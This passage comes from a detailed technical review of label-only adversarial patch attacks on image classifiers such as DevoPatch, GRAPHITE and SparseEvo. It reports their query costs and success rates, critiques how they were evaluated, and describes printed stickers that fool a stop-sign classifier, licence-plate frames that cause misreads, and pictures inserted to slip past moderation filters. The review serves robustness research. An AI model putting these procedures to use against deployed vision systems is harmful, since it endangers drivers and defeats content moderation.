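| Mixer-B | 14.76% | 1,337 | 25.54% | 1,275 |

A square patch that covers 23.78% of the image is 109 pixels wide, almost half the image's width, and one that covers 10% is 71 pixels wide. Anyone looking at the image would notice either patch.

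At the 2018 price of about $2,400 per million queries, a targeted attack on ResNet-152 would cost about $3 if the attacker stopped as soon as they had the smallest patch, and about $120 if they used the whole budget of 50,000 queries. Queries are much cheaper for a researcher who can run the model locally. Chen and colleagues needed 6.33 hours on one graphics processor to make 10,000 queries for each of the 1,000 images, or about 23 seconds per image.

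Attacks on ViT-B and Mixer-B needed larger patches than attacks on ResNet-152. Chen and colleagues conclude that these two models are more robust to label-only patch attacks, and suggest that cutting the image into squares limits how much one altered region affects the prediction. The evidence is stronger for untargeted attacks, where the patches were 38% and 48% larger, than for targeted attacks, where they were only 9% and 7% larger. For comparison, the average patch size on ResNet-152 varied between 22.2% and 23.8% when Chen and colleagues resampled the target-class photographs.

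They also tuned DevoPatch on ResNet-152 alone. The ResNet-152 results in the main test are identical to those in the tuning experiments, so they seem to have chosen the settings on the same images they used for the main test. This shouldn't matter much for ResNet-152, since nearby initialisation rates give almost the same patch area. But different settings might have produced smaller patches on the other two models.

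Chen and colleagues report an upper bound on the area that a targeted attack of this kind requires, although they call it a lower bound. A successful attack shows that its patch is large enough, but a better attack might need a smaller one. In their own experiments with higher mutation rates, they found smaller patches on ResNet-152.

### Why every attack succeeds

DevoPatch had a 100% success rate on all three models and at every search setting that Chen and colleagues tried. This follows almost entirely from the design, because every starting window already produces the target class, and a new window can replace an old one only if it also produces that class. The attack could fail only if the model stopped returning the target class for the fallback image, which is the target-class photograph with a thin strip of the victim image at its edge.

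*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that any attack allowed to change an image without limit should eventually succeed every time, "even if only by switching the input" to a real example of the other class. The guide recommends reporting how large a change the attack needed instead of how often it succeeded. Alternatively, it suggests setting a limit and counting every larger change as a failure.

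The meaningful result for DevoPatch is therefore the patch area. A search that made no progress would also have a 100% success rate, but its patches would cover about 42% of the image or more.

### Queries that cannot change the outcome

The published algorithm makes some queries that the attacker could know in advance are useless, because a window's area can be calculated before it is submitted. In the worked step, suppose the difference had been (−3, −2, +3, +3) and the noise zero. The new window would be 96 × 95 pixels, an area of 9,120. The worst candidate has an area of 8,600, so the new window couldn't replace it even if the model returned "toaster".

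Skipping such queries would not change the final patch. It would save the most queries late in the search, once the ten candidates are identical, because about half of the noise patterns then produce a window no smaller than the current one. The attacker could also keep a list of windows already tried. With only 81 noise patterns, many late queries must repeat earlier ones, and an ordinary classifier returns the same label each time.

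*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) uses a fitness rule similar to DevoPatch's in DACES, an untargeted attack that alters the whole image. Each candidate's score is its distance from the victim image, plus a very large penalty if the model still returns the true class. In each round, DACES draws 23 new candidates, ranks them, and uses the best ones to decide where to draw the next set.

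Querying all 23 every time would use up the budget quickly, so DACES works in three stages:

- At first it queries only the candidate closest to the victim image. If that one gets a wrong label, DACES assumes that the others, which are further away, do too.
- Once the closest candidate has received the true label, DACES queries the six or so that influence the next round most.
- When three quarters of those receive the true label, the search is close to the border between classes, and DACES queries the whole set.

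It can return from the third stage to the second, but never to the first. This selective querying allowed 80% more rounds on the same query budget. Nearly all of the saved queries came from the second stage.

DACES takes a risk when it skips a query, because a candidate further from the victim image may still have the true label. DevoPatch could safely skip any window too large to replace a candidate, but it would probably save a smaller share of its queries, since it would still have to test all the other windows.

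### The limits of one copied rectangle

An attacker may have room for only a small patch, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often DevoPatch succeeds within a fixed area, and this rate can't be calculated from the average patch area. If every patch covered 24% of the image, no attack would succeed within a 5% limit. If three quarters of the patches covered 5% and the rest covered 81%, the average would still be 24%, but 75% of attacks would succeed within that limit.

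Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, do report success at fixed limits, for a label-only attack that changes scattered colour values. Like DevoPatch, RLGPA starts from an image that already has the wanted label, and it never invents new colours. It picks a group of changed values, restores them to those of the victim image, and keeps the restoration if the label holds. The values can be anywhere in the image, and a learned rule decides how large the groups should be and which to test first. These are its targeted success rates on 200 ImageNet images and the classifier ResNet-50:

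| Largest share of colour values changed | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.5% | 27.0% | 75.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

After 20,000 queries, RLGPA's median attack changed 0.34% of the colour values. Each pixel has three, so these changes affected at most about 1% of the pixels, compared with DevoPatch's average of 23.78%. The two tests used different classifiers, and RLGPA made many more queries. But DevoPatch's targeted patches still covered about 21% of the image after some 7,000 queries, so the extra queries probably don't explain most of the gap. SparseEvo, an older attack that also changes scattered values, reached a median of 0.70% in Zhou and colleagues' test, which suggests that RLGPA's learned rule isn't the main reason either. The main reason seems to be that DevoPatch keeps the whole change inside one rectangle. A real sticker would also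 have to cover a larger area than a scattered attack, since nobody can put hundreds of scattered pixels on an object.

A sticker can also have other shapes, and its colours can be optimised instead of taken from a photograph. Brown and colleagues showed that optimised colours can work much better than an ordinary picture of the target class. DevoPatch can't make this kind of improvement because its fitness rule doesn't reward a better colour inside the window. The area, and therefore the fitness, stays the same even if the new colour would later allow the window to shrink.

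## Why a pasted fragment changes the answer, and whether that is an attack

When DevoPatch pastes part of a toaster photograph onto a photograph of a banana, it hides part of the banana and shows part of a toaster. If hiding the banana is enough to change the label, a plain coloured rectangle should work nearly as well. If the toaster changes the label, the model may be right, because the altered picture does contain a toaster.

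### Plain colours instead of a photograph

Chen and colleagues reran DevoPatch on ResNet-152 with a plain coloured image in place of the photograph. These are the averages for untargeted attacks:

| What the patch shows | Patch area | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| White | 15.26% | 1,404 |
| Pink | 15.06% | 1,380 |
| Blue | 13.98% | 1,334 |
| Green | 13.68% | 1,297 |
| Yellow | 13.54% | 1,351 |
| Part of a photograph | 10.00% | 1,350 |

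A plain rectangle shows no object, so it presumably changes the label mainly by hiding what was there. It needs 35% to 53% more area than a piece of a photograph, but still covers only about a seventh of the image. So much of DevoPatch's untargeted success seems to come from covering the object. The evidence is indirect, because a smooth white area could resemble some white object, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much of each object the patches covered.

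In targeted attacks, plain colours rarely succeeded, though the exact rates are unclear. The paper prints values from 0.07 to 0.12 in a column of percentages, but 0.07% of 1,000 images is less than one image. If the values are fractions, the rates are 7% to 12%, still far below the 100% that DevoPatch achieves with photographs of the target class. Part of that gap follows from the design, since DevoPatch can always use a nearly complete toaster photograph if smaller patches fail, an option it lacks with a plain white image. The result still fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that a targeted patch has to contain something typical of the target class.

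### Where the patch goes

If covering the object matters, so should the patch's position. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, took ten ready-made universal patches, which other researchers had optimised with gradients, and pasted them at thousands of positions on ImageNet photographs. Any wrong label counted as a success. These are the success rates of two of the patches on ResNet-50, at 50 × 50 pixels, or 5% of the image:

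| Position | "Plate" patch | "Guitar" patch |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four preset positions near the centre | 32% | 27% |
| Random | 39% | 32% |
| Over as much of the object as possible | 46% | 36% |
| Best position for each image | 84% | 94% |

Kimhi and colleagues located the object with a segmentation model, which estimates whether each pixel belongs to an object or the background. This requires no queries to the classifier under attack. Across five classifiers, placing the "plate" patch this way raised its success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points over random placement.

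The best position is far better still, so covering the object only partly explains the effect. In Kimhi and colleagues' examples, most of the sensitive positions lie on the object, but much of the object isn't especially sensitive. An attacker who wants the best position has to search for it, as DevoPatch does.

The benchmark includes no plain-coloured patches, so it can't separate the effect of covering something from the effect of the patch's content. Kimhi and colleagues call it exhaustive, but they report about 110 million model runs, less than 1% of the 19 billion needed to test every combination of image, patch, size and position. The figures for the best position may therefore come from a small part of the collection.

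A test that fixes the patch's position can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can put the patch somewhere else. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) proposes a defence against patches and tests it with patches only in the corners of the image, partly because flaws in medical scans often appear near the edges.

### How much the choice of photograph matters

Chen and colleagues kept the victim images fixed and drew a new set of photographs to paste five times. The average patch area varied by only 0.2 percentage points in untargeted attacks and 1.6 in targeted ones. They conclude that the choice of photograph has very little effect.

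That is true of the average over 1,000 images, but probably not of a single image. The five targeted averages have a standard deviation of 0.60 percentage points. An average over 1,000 independent images varies about 32 times less (the square root of 1,000) than a single image, so the patch size for one image would typically vary by about 19 points from one draw to the next. This estimate is rough because it uses only five draws, and some of the variation comes from the search itself. But an attacker who tried several toaster photographs on the same banana could probably get a much smaller patch, using about 1,250 queries per photograph.

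The photographs don't have to come from the benchmark. Chen and colleagues collected 100 pictures from the Internet, and all the attacks that used them succeeded. The average targeted areas were similar:

| Model | Benchmark photographs | Internet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 24.10% | 25.55% |
| ViT-B | 29.80% | 26.34% |
| Mixer-B | 25.73% | 25.43% |

With so few pictures, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In practice, an attacker needs no access to the training data.

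### Attention maps and other models

Chen and colleagues used Grad-CAM to see which part of an attacked image produced the new label. Grad-CAM uses a model's gradients to draw a heat map of the areas that contribute most to a chosen class's score. This requires access to the model itself, so an attacker who sees only the predicted label couldn't do it.

On the original photographs, the heat map for the correct class was brightest on the object. Chen and colleagues also computed the target class's heat map on the unaltered victim image, and it didn't focus on the object. After the attack, the heat map for the predicted class was brightest on the patch. This confirms, at least for the examples shown, that the patch produces the new label. The heat maps can't show whether that label is a mistake, because a model that correctly recognised a toaster in the patch would produce the same kind of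 map.

A second experiment separates the patch's content from its position. Chen and colleagues took the rectangles that DevoPatch had found and filled them with colours optimised by the gradient method of Brown and colleagues. Both kinds of patch always fooled the model they were made for. Chen and colleagues then tried them on the other two models, with these success rates:

| Made for → tried on | Untargeted, photograph | Untargeted, optimised | Targeted, photograph | Targeted, optimised |
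|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 → ViT-B | 7.5% | 5.3% | 10.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 → Mixer-B | 10.3% | 9.3% | 14.6% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B → ResNet-152 | 24.7% | 19.6% | 18.2% | 0% |
| ViT-B → Mixer-B | 15.8% | 15.5% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Mixer-B → ResNet-152 | 30.5% | 21.6% | 20.3% | 0% |
| Mixer-B → ViT-B | 15.7% | 11.0% | 15.5% | 0% |

In untargeted attacks, the photographs did only somewhat better than the optimised colours. That is expected if the patch works largely by covering the object, since both kinds cover the same pixels.

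In targeted attacks, the optimised colours almost never worked on a second model, while the photographs worked 10% to 20% of the time. The optimised colours seem to exploit details specific to one model. A piece of a toaster photograph contains features that different models associate with toasters, presumably because real toasters have them.

Patches made for ResNet-152 transferred worst, perhaps because they were the smallest.

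### The collage objection

These results strengthen the suspicion that a targeted DevoPatch attack is just a collage. If part of a real toaster fills a quarter of the picture and covers most of the banana, "toaster" may be a fair description of the picture. The earlier rule against submitting a photograph of a toaster would then exclude many of DevoPatch's results too.

Developers even train classifiers on such collages. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) cuts a rectangle from one training photograph and pastes it into another at the same position, as DevoPatch does to build its attacked images. It divides the label in proportion to area, so if a piece of a cat photograph covers 40% of a dog photograph, the correct label is 60% "dog" and 40% "cat". Training on these mixtures reduced ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet from 23.68% to 21.40%, and the method is now widely used.

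By the area rule, the average targeted patch would make the banana photograph 24% "toaster" and 76% "banana", so a model that answered "toaster" would be wrong. But area is a poor guide to what a picture shows, because much of a photograph is background. Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *OA-CutMix*, propose counting only the pixels that belong to the labelled objects:

share of "toaster" = visible toaster pixels / (visible toaster pixels + visible banana pixels)

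Suppose the banana takes up 6,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. The patch covers 12,000 pixels, or 24% of the picture, and hides 4,500 pixels of the banana. It shows 5,000 pixels of toaster, and the rest is kitchen wall. The picture now contains 5,000 pixels of toaster and 1,500 of banana, so its label should be 77% "toaster".

Nauen and colleagues found that the two rules differ by 21.5 percentage points on average for random mixtures. In 3.7% of random ImageNet mixtures, the pasted rectangle completely hid the object in the first photograph. DevoPatch probably hides the object completely more often than random rectangles of the same size do, because its search keeps only rectangles that change the label. Vision transformers trained with labels based on object pixels reached an average accuracy of 75.9% over six tests, compared with 74.0% for the area rule.

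The benchmark's labels add to the problem. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet images from which Chen and colleagues drew their test pictures. They found that 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label and that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. The original label often reflects the search term used to find the photograph, and may not name the most prominent object.

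One of their examples is a photograph labelled "barbershop" that also shows a television, a vase and two clocks. If a patch made a model answer "television", this would count as a successful untargeted attack, even though "television" was already a valid answer for the original picture. If graders accept any visible object, as Volkov and colleagues do, pasting in a recognisable toaster makes "toaster" a correct answer.

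### Replies to the objection

DevoPatch shrinks the window without requiring the remaining piece to be recognisable as a toaster, so some final patches may show only a corner of the toaster, or a bit of kitchen that tends to appear near toasters. The average area of 24% doesn't show how many patches are like this.

The transfer results also suggest that not every patch plainly shows the target object. If every patch did, other good classifiers should usually name the object, yet about 80% to 90% of the targeted patches failed on a second model. This is only moderate evidence, because each patch is close to the smallest that works on the first model, and two models could easily disagree about such a borderline picture even if the object were visible.

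Patches on faces are smaller. Chen and colleagues used DevoPatch to attack three face-verification systems, which compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. It always succeeded, using pieces of other people's faces. To stop two photographs of the same person from matching, it covered between 2.6% and 11.1% of the image on average, depending on the system and the photographs. To make photographs of two different people match, it covered between 4.6% and 12.4%. Few people would call a portrait a picture of someone else because a twentieth of it came from that person's photograph. These percentages are of the whole image, though, so the patch may cover a larger share of the face.

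Natural fragments can also mislead a model when they don't show the target class. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used gradients to generate patches that made a ResNet50 label bees as flies. The patches contained brightly coloured circles, so the team pasted a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee. The model went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly", although the picture contained no fly.

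Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search for such "copy/paste" attacks:

1. Generate ten artificial patches that make images of one class look like another class to the model.
2. Run about 265,000 natural pictures through the model, and find the 300 whose internal representations are most like those of the artificial patches. Leave out any picture for which the target class is among the model's ten most likely labels.
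3. Paste the 300 pictures at random positions into 50 images of the first class, and keep the ten that raise the model's confidence in the target class the most.

Pasting a picture of a cat onto an image of an envelope, for example, tends to make the model predict "carton". Each pasted picture covered about 15% of the image. Across 5,000 pairs of similar classes, 6.9% of the selected pictures produced the target label on at least half the images, compared with 10.4% of pieces cut from the centre of real target-class photographs. So content from the target class helps, but unrelated content can be nearly as effective.

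This only partly answers the objection. DevoPatch usually has to make a classifier mistake one class for an unrelated one, and copy/paste attacks are much weaker in such cases. When Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell tried to get clothing classified as traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 pasted pictures worked on at least half the images, although 54% worked on at least one. Their filter also let through some pictures that resembled the target class, such as African elephants that caused hippopotamuses to be labelled "Indian elephant". DevoPatch also takes its targeted patches from photographs of the target class, so the fact that pasted cats and traffic lights can mislead a classifier doesn't show that its toaster fragments are misleading too.

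A collage can also do harm when the model's answer is defensible. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues mention that people have evaded pornography filters by inserting other pictures into the images. The filter's label may correctly describe the inserted picture, but the filter has still missed the pornography. The owner of a moderation system cares whether the patch hides the forbidden content from the model while leaving it visible to people.

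### Asking people what the pictures show

The most direct way to tell whether a pasted fragment counts as an attack is to have people label the final images. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues define a successful attack as one where the model's answer differs from that of a reliable judge, such as a human. Chen and colleagues report no human labels.

Researchers have run this kind of check on other attacks. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that three online workers labelled each of 4,800 attacked images, and the majority vote matched the true class 99.2% of the time. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group labelled 2,629 images that had fooled a strong classifier, and the unaltered versions. Both studies used at most 12 classes, which are much easier to label than ImageNet's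 1,000.

For DevoPatch, people could look at each picture briefly and say whether they immediately notice a banana, a toaster, both or neither, without having to search through 1,000 classes. Volkov and colleagues already mark objects as "dominant" if a person notices them at once. If people notice only the banana, the model is wrong and the attack is real. If they notice only the toaster, the model is right. If they notice both, either answer is valid, and the patch has only changed which one the model gives.

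The same people should also see the unaltered photographs and versions with a plain rectangle in the same place, to show how often covering the banana makes it unrecognisable to people. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human tests of attacks that may change an image freely, criticises earlier studies for lacking statistically significant results. The margin of error on each percentage would be up to about 7 points with 200 attacked images and about 3 points with all 1,000.

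For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues could check without human judges whether the model is labeling the pasted object. They could compare each new label with the class of the photograph the fragment came from. If the two rarely match, the model usually isn't labeling the pasted object.

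## Cutting an irregular region that survives changes of view

DevoPatch tests every patch on one fixed picture, but a sticker on a real sign has to keep working as the camera moves and the light changes. It also doesn't have to be a rectangle. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) presents a label-only attack for this situation. The attack lays a picture of one traffic sign over another and cuts away small squares as long as the model still predicts the attacker's chosen label under most simulated views. Then it adjusts the colours of what is left.

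### Turning labels into a percentage

GRAPHITE doesn't judge a patch by a single label. It makes 100 altered copies of the attacked image, submits them all, and counts how many get the target label. The resulting share is the transform-robustness:

TR(M, δ) = (1/n) · Σ [f(T_i(x′)) = t]

Here x′ is the attacked image with mask M and patch content δ, and T_i is the i-th of n random changes of view. The bracket is 1 if the model returns the target class t, and 0 otherwise.

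For each change of view, GRAPHITE turns the sign by up to 50 degrees to either side, shifts the crop slightly, brightens or darkens the image, and blurs the patch. To change the lighting, it raises every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1) to a random power between 1/3.5 and 3.5, so a mid-grey of 0.5 can become anything from 0.09 (nearly black) to 0.82.

Suppose the victim is a stop sign, the overlay shows a speed limit of 30, and the model returns "30" for 92 of 100 views. Cutting one square out of the overlay leaves the count at 92, while cutting a different square lowers it to 71, so the second square matters far more. A single label for the straight-on picture wouldn't reveal this difference if the model returns "30" after either cut, as it may well do.

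Ilyas and colleagues also averaged labels over noisy copies, but their noise was so faint that it changed the label only at the border between classes. Turning a sign by 40 degrees is a much larger change, so the labels can vary even when the straight-on picture is well inside the target class. The signal still disappears when all the views agree, because a small change to the patch usually leaves the count at 0% or 100%.

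Feng and colleagues combine robustness and size in one objective. The attacker should choose M and δ to minimise

λ · ‖M‖₀ − TR(M, δ)

where ‖M‖₀ is the size of the mask and λ sets how much robustness the attacker will give up for a smaller patch. They prove that finding the best mask is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. GRAPHITE therefore settles for a good mask. It first cuts the mask with the colours fixed, then improves the colours with the mask fixed.

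### From overlay to stickers

The attack works on a coarse grid of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges the result to fit the photograph. It proceeds in five steps:

1. **Cover the sign.** The mask starts as the whole victim sign, and the target-class image fills it. The attacker needs to know the sign's outline, which a segmentation model could supply.
2. **Rank the squares.** For each 4 × 4 square that overlaps the sign, GRAPHITE cuts out that square alone, measures the robustness, and puts the square back. It then sorts the squares from the smallest loss of robustness to the largest.
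3. **Make a coarse cut.** It drops the least important squares all at once, using repeated halving to find how far down the list it can go while the robustness stays at 85% or more. If even the full overlay falls short of 85%, it drops nothing.
4. **Make a fine cut.** It goes through the remaining squares in order and removes each one if this improves the objective and keeps the robustness at 65% or more.
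5. **Improve the colours.** It keeps the mask and changes the colours inside it to raise the robustness.

The ranking measures the effect of removing each square from the overlay, because adding squares individually to the untouched victim gives no information. When Feng and colleagues tried adding single squares of the target sign, the robustness was about 0% for nearly all of them. Size also matters, since removing a square of one pixel would rarely change the count, and much larger squares would restrict the shapes that the mask can take.

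Feng and colleagues set λ to 5 but don't give the unit for the mask's size. If it were pixels, every cut would improve the objective, and only the 65% floor would end the cutting. If it is the share of the grid, a 4 × 4 square is 1.6%, and removing it improves the objective whenever the robustness falls by less than about 8 percentage points.

For the colours, GRAPHITE estimates a slope from random nudges. It draws a random direction u, moves the colours a distance β along it, and calculates

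ĝ = [TR(M, δ + β·u) − TR(M, δ)] / β · u

ĝ points along u if the nudge raises the robustness, say from 70% to 74%, and the opposite way if the robustness falls. GRAPHITE uses ten random directions for each estimate and then uses ĝ to adjust the colours. In the paper, this step subtracts ĝ, which would make the patch worse, so the working attack presumably adds it.

To check that robustness changes smoothly enough for this, Feng and colleagues measured it with 1,000 views during three attacks on a stop sign. Moving the colours by one unit of distance changed robustness by at most 5.6 percentage points. There are therefore no sudden jumps, but the changes are small and hard to measure. With 100 freshly drawn views, measurements of a true robustness of 78% typically vary by about 4 points. Testing both versions of the patch under the same 100 views would cancel much of that noise.

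### The query bill

Every measurement of robustness takes 100 queries. Feng and colleagues give a formula for each stage of the cutting, but not the number of squares. The grid has room for 841 overlapping 4 × 4 squares, and a sign that doesn't fill the picture touches fewer. If it touches 700, and half of them survive the coarse cut, the bill looks like this:

| Stage | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
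| Ranking | 100 views × 700 squares | 70,000 |
| Coarse cut | 100 views × about 10 halvings | 1,000 |
| Fine cut | 100 views × 350 squares | 35,000 |
| Colours | fixed budget | 20,000 |
| **Total** | | **126,000** |

The reported average is also 126,000 queries per pair of signs, though other splits between ranking and fine cutting would also give that total. The squares must overlap heavily, because if they were two pixels apart, at most 225 would fit on the grid and the whole attack could take no more than about 66,000 queries.

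The colour stage can make only about 18 estimates with its 20,000 queries, because an estimate from ten directions needs eleven measurements, which take 1,100 queries.

Ranking is probably the most expensive stage, and it achieves surprisingly little. In one variant, Feng and colleagues put the squares in random order and skipped the coarse cut. These are the averages over all pairs of signs:

| Version | Transform-robustness | Patch area | Queries |
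|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 77.8% | 16.6% | 126,000 |
| Random order | 76.4% | 17.2% | 62,100 |
| Random order, one view | 19.9% | 11.0% | 572 |

Ranking the squares doubles the number of queries and improves robustness by 1.4 points and area by half a percentage point. An attacker who pays per query would do better to skip the ranking.

### Results on 1,806 pairs of signs

Feng and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on a German collection of traffic signs, with the German stop signs replaced by American ones. The classifier distinguishes 43 classes and labels 97.7% of its test images correctly. They tried to make it mistake every class for every other, a total of 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs. They took the pictures for these attacks from the Internet, except for a stop sign they photographed themselves. They seem to have used only one picture per class, so the test covers every pair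 of classes but gives little evidence of how results vary between photographs of the same sign.

The average robustness was 77.8%, but the results that the paper prints for 90 of the pairs vary widely. GRAPHITE needed only 13 of the grid's 1,024 pixels to turn a speed limit of 80 into one of 30, with 97% robustness. Its attempt to turn a yield sign into a stop sign had 0% robustness.

The abstract reports attacks on all 1,806 pairs, but three of these 90 have a robustness of 0%. In 14 of the 90, all with triangular victim signs, the mask seems never to have become smaller than the whole sign. A large round or octagonal sign doesn't fit inside a triangle, so the overlay starts with a low robustness and GRAPHITE can't cut anything without lowering it further. One of these 14 reached 84% by replacing an entire caution sign with part of a speed-limit sign. This is the collage problem again, because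 a driver might well see a speed-limit sign too.

When Feng and colleagues allowed the patch to extend beyond the victim sign, the average robustness rose to 86.7% and the average area fell to 14.4%, with 149,000 queries. Such a patch would not fit on the sign as a sticker.

### What 566 queries buy

GRAPHITE's most striking claim, that it succeeds on 92.2% of pairs with an average of 566 queries, comes from the last row of the table. A pair counted as a success if its robustness was above 0%, meaning that the model returned the target class for at least one of the 100 views used in the final test. Robustness averaged about 22% over the 1,665 successful pairs, so even these patches failed in roughly four out of five views on average.

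With a single view, the measured robustness can only be 0% or 100%, so the attack loses its graded signal. Like DevoPatch, it then removes pieces for as long as the label stays the same. The colour stage should achieve almost nothing, because most small colour changes leave that view's label unchanged.

Feng and colleagues contrast GRAPHITE's 566 queries with the tens or hundreds of thousands that other label-only attacks need. But those attacks have to make a change too faint to notice, while GRAPHITE leaves a visible patch on a tenth of the picture. DevoPatch, a closer comparison, needed about 1,250 queries per targeted attack on ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes.

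An attacker can choose any setting between the two extremes. Using more views gives smaller, more robust patches but takes more queries. A tighter cap on patch area makes the patch less robust and also takes more queries, because the attack has to keep cutting for longer.

### Stickers on a real stop sign

Feng and colleagues printed the patches for three attacks and stuck them on a 30-inch stop sign. They photographed it five times from each of 14 positions, at distances from 5 to 40 feet and angles up to 45 degrees, in three kinds of light. They also filmed the sign while driving towards it on a private lot and tested every tenth frame. The figures below are the share of images that got the target label:

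| Target sign | Simulated views | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% |
| Turn left ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 19% |

The classifier labeled the unaltered sign correctly in at least 95.7% of the photographs in each kind of light, so its ordinary errors don't explain the attacks' success. Two of the attacks worked better on the real sign than in simulation. These are strong results for an attacker who sees only labels, although they come from one victim sign.

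The third attack, which appears only in an appendix, shows how the simulation can mislead. The patch contained areas of pure blue, with colour values (0, 0, 1) on a 0-to-1 scale. The simulation varied the lighting by raising colour values to a positive power, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so it never altered this blue, but printing and sunlight did. When Feng and colleagues darkened the outdoor photographs digitally, the success rate rose from 0% to 52.9%. Transform-robustness therefore predicts performance only under the kinds of change that the attacker simulated.

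They also attacked OpenALPR, a program that reads licence plates, with printed frames that go around the plate. Any misreading counted as success. The attack began with a grey rectangle over the plate, ended with a patch confined to the frame, and needed about 12,950 queries on average. With the frame, the program misread a Washington plate in 82.5% of 40 photographs and a Michigan plate in 67.5%. Without it, the program always read the Washington plate correctly but misread the Michigan plate in 17.5% of photographs, so the frame's effect on the Michigan plate was smaller.

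### Why existing attacks didn't adapt

Before settling on this design, Feng and colleagues tried simpler ones. All of them alternated between attacking the image and deleting the pixel that seemed to matter least, a scheme borrowed from an attack with gradient access. They tested three versions on 90 pairs of signs. The averages cover successful attacks only:

| Attack used between deletions | Successes | Transform-robustness | Patch area | Queries |
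|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the border, one view | 90 | 1.5% | 24% | 920,000 |
| Distance to the border, many views | 81 | 80.0% | 59% | 1,959,000 |
| GRAPHITE's colour step | 81 | 97.9% | 97% | 5,500 |

The first version uses Cheng and colleagues' method, which searches for the direction in which the target class is closest. The method finds a point just across the boundary between classes, so almost any change of view moves the image back across it.

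The second version accepts an image only if at least 80% of its views get the target label. It then discards the exact percentage, so 79% and 3% both count as failure. Measuring a single distance takes several such tests, each with many views. The search also stayed close to its starting direction, which left the target sign plainly visible.

The third version raises the robustness directly. But once nearly all views get the target label, small nudges no longer change the count of views that do, and the estimated slope falls to zero. The attack then can't identify the least important pixel, so it stops after a round or two with almost the whole picture still covered. GRAPHITE avoids this by cutting first, and by cutting squares large enough to change the count.

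Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, found a similar problem even when the view did not change. They modified HopSkipJump so that, after each round, it restored as many pixels of the victim image as it could. On small images, an average of 94% of the pixels still differed from the victim image after 20,000 queries, because each new round altered the whole picture and undid the restoration.

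### SparseEvo and scattered pixels

SparseEvo, the attack Vo and colleagues propose instead, also takes its colours from a target-class image, but it chooses separately for each of the 50,176 pixels whether to show that image or the victim. A candidate is a list with a one or a zero for each pixel. SparseEvo keeps ten candidates, which are nearly all ones at the start. Each candidate's score is its distance from the victim image, or infinity if the label is wrong.

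Here is one step on a picture of six pixels:

| | Pixels |
|---|---|
| Best candidate | 1 1 0 1 1 1 |
| Random mixture of two others | 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| Ones that appear in both | 1 0 0 1 1 1 |
| After clearing one more at random | 1 0 0 1 1 0 |

As in DevoPatch, the new candidate replaces the worst of the ten if it has a better score.

A new candidate never contains a pixel that the best one lacks, so it becomes the new best whenever its label holds. After about ten successes, all the starting candidates are gone, and each remaining candidate contains all the pixels of the ones that came after it. Mixing two of the others then can't remove anything from the best, so the published rules only clear random pixels, 0.1% of those remaining at a time in a targeted attack. The reported results fit this, since 76% of the pixels were still changed on average after 500 queries, as they would be after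 roughly 270 successful clearings.

This simple procedure is far better than Pointwise, a 2019 attack that Vo and colleagues identify as the first label-only attack to minimise the number of changed pixels. Pointwise restores one colour value per query. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so 20,000 queries can restore at most 13% of them. A pixel returns to normal only when all three of its values are restored, which happens by chance for 0.13³, or about 0.2%, of pixels. In the tests, Pointwise left a median of 99.75% of the pixels changed.

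In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, SparseEvo changed a median of 5.11% of pixels after 10,000 queries and 0.76% after 20,000. In one example, changing 78 pixels was enough to get a traffic light classified as a "street sign". Untargeted attacks, which started from random noise instead of another photograph, reached a median of 0.08%, or about 40 pixels, within 2,000 queries.

These results also complicate the finding that vision transformers resist label-only patches better than convolutional networks, because the ranking depends on the kind of attack and the number of queries. With a limit of 2% of the pixels and 10,000 queries, targeted SparseEvo attacks failed on 67% of attempts against ResNet-50 but 20% against a vision transformer. After 20,000 queries, both failure rates were about 2%. The transformer was more robust than ResNet-50 to untargeted attacks, as it was to DevoPatch.

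Newer attacks have overtaken SparseEvo on large images. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, 71.5% of SparseEvo's targeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded while changing at most 1% of the colour values after 20,000 queries, compared with 88.5% for RLGPA. On small images with only 1,000 queries, however, SparseEvo succeeded on 90% of images while changing at most 5% of the values, compared with 24% for RLGPA. *SegPAR* (2026) extends label-only attacks that change scattered pixels to segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, and still uses SparseEvo as a baseline.

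### Several irregular patches at once

The gradient version of GRAPHITE gives some idea of how much a free shape helps. On 90 pairs of signs, its masks covered 8.8% of the image on average and reached 77.5% robustness. A fixed square that covered 6.9%, with its colours also optimised by gradients, reached only 10.2%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because Feng and colleagues tried the square only in the centre and the four corners of the picture, and a square in a corner may miss most of the sign.

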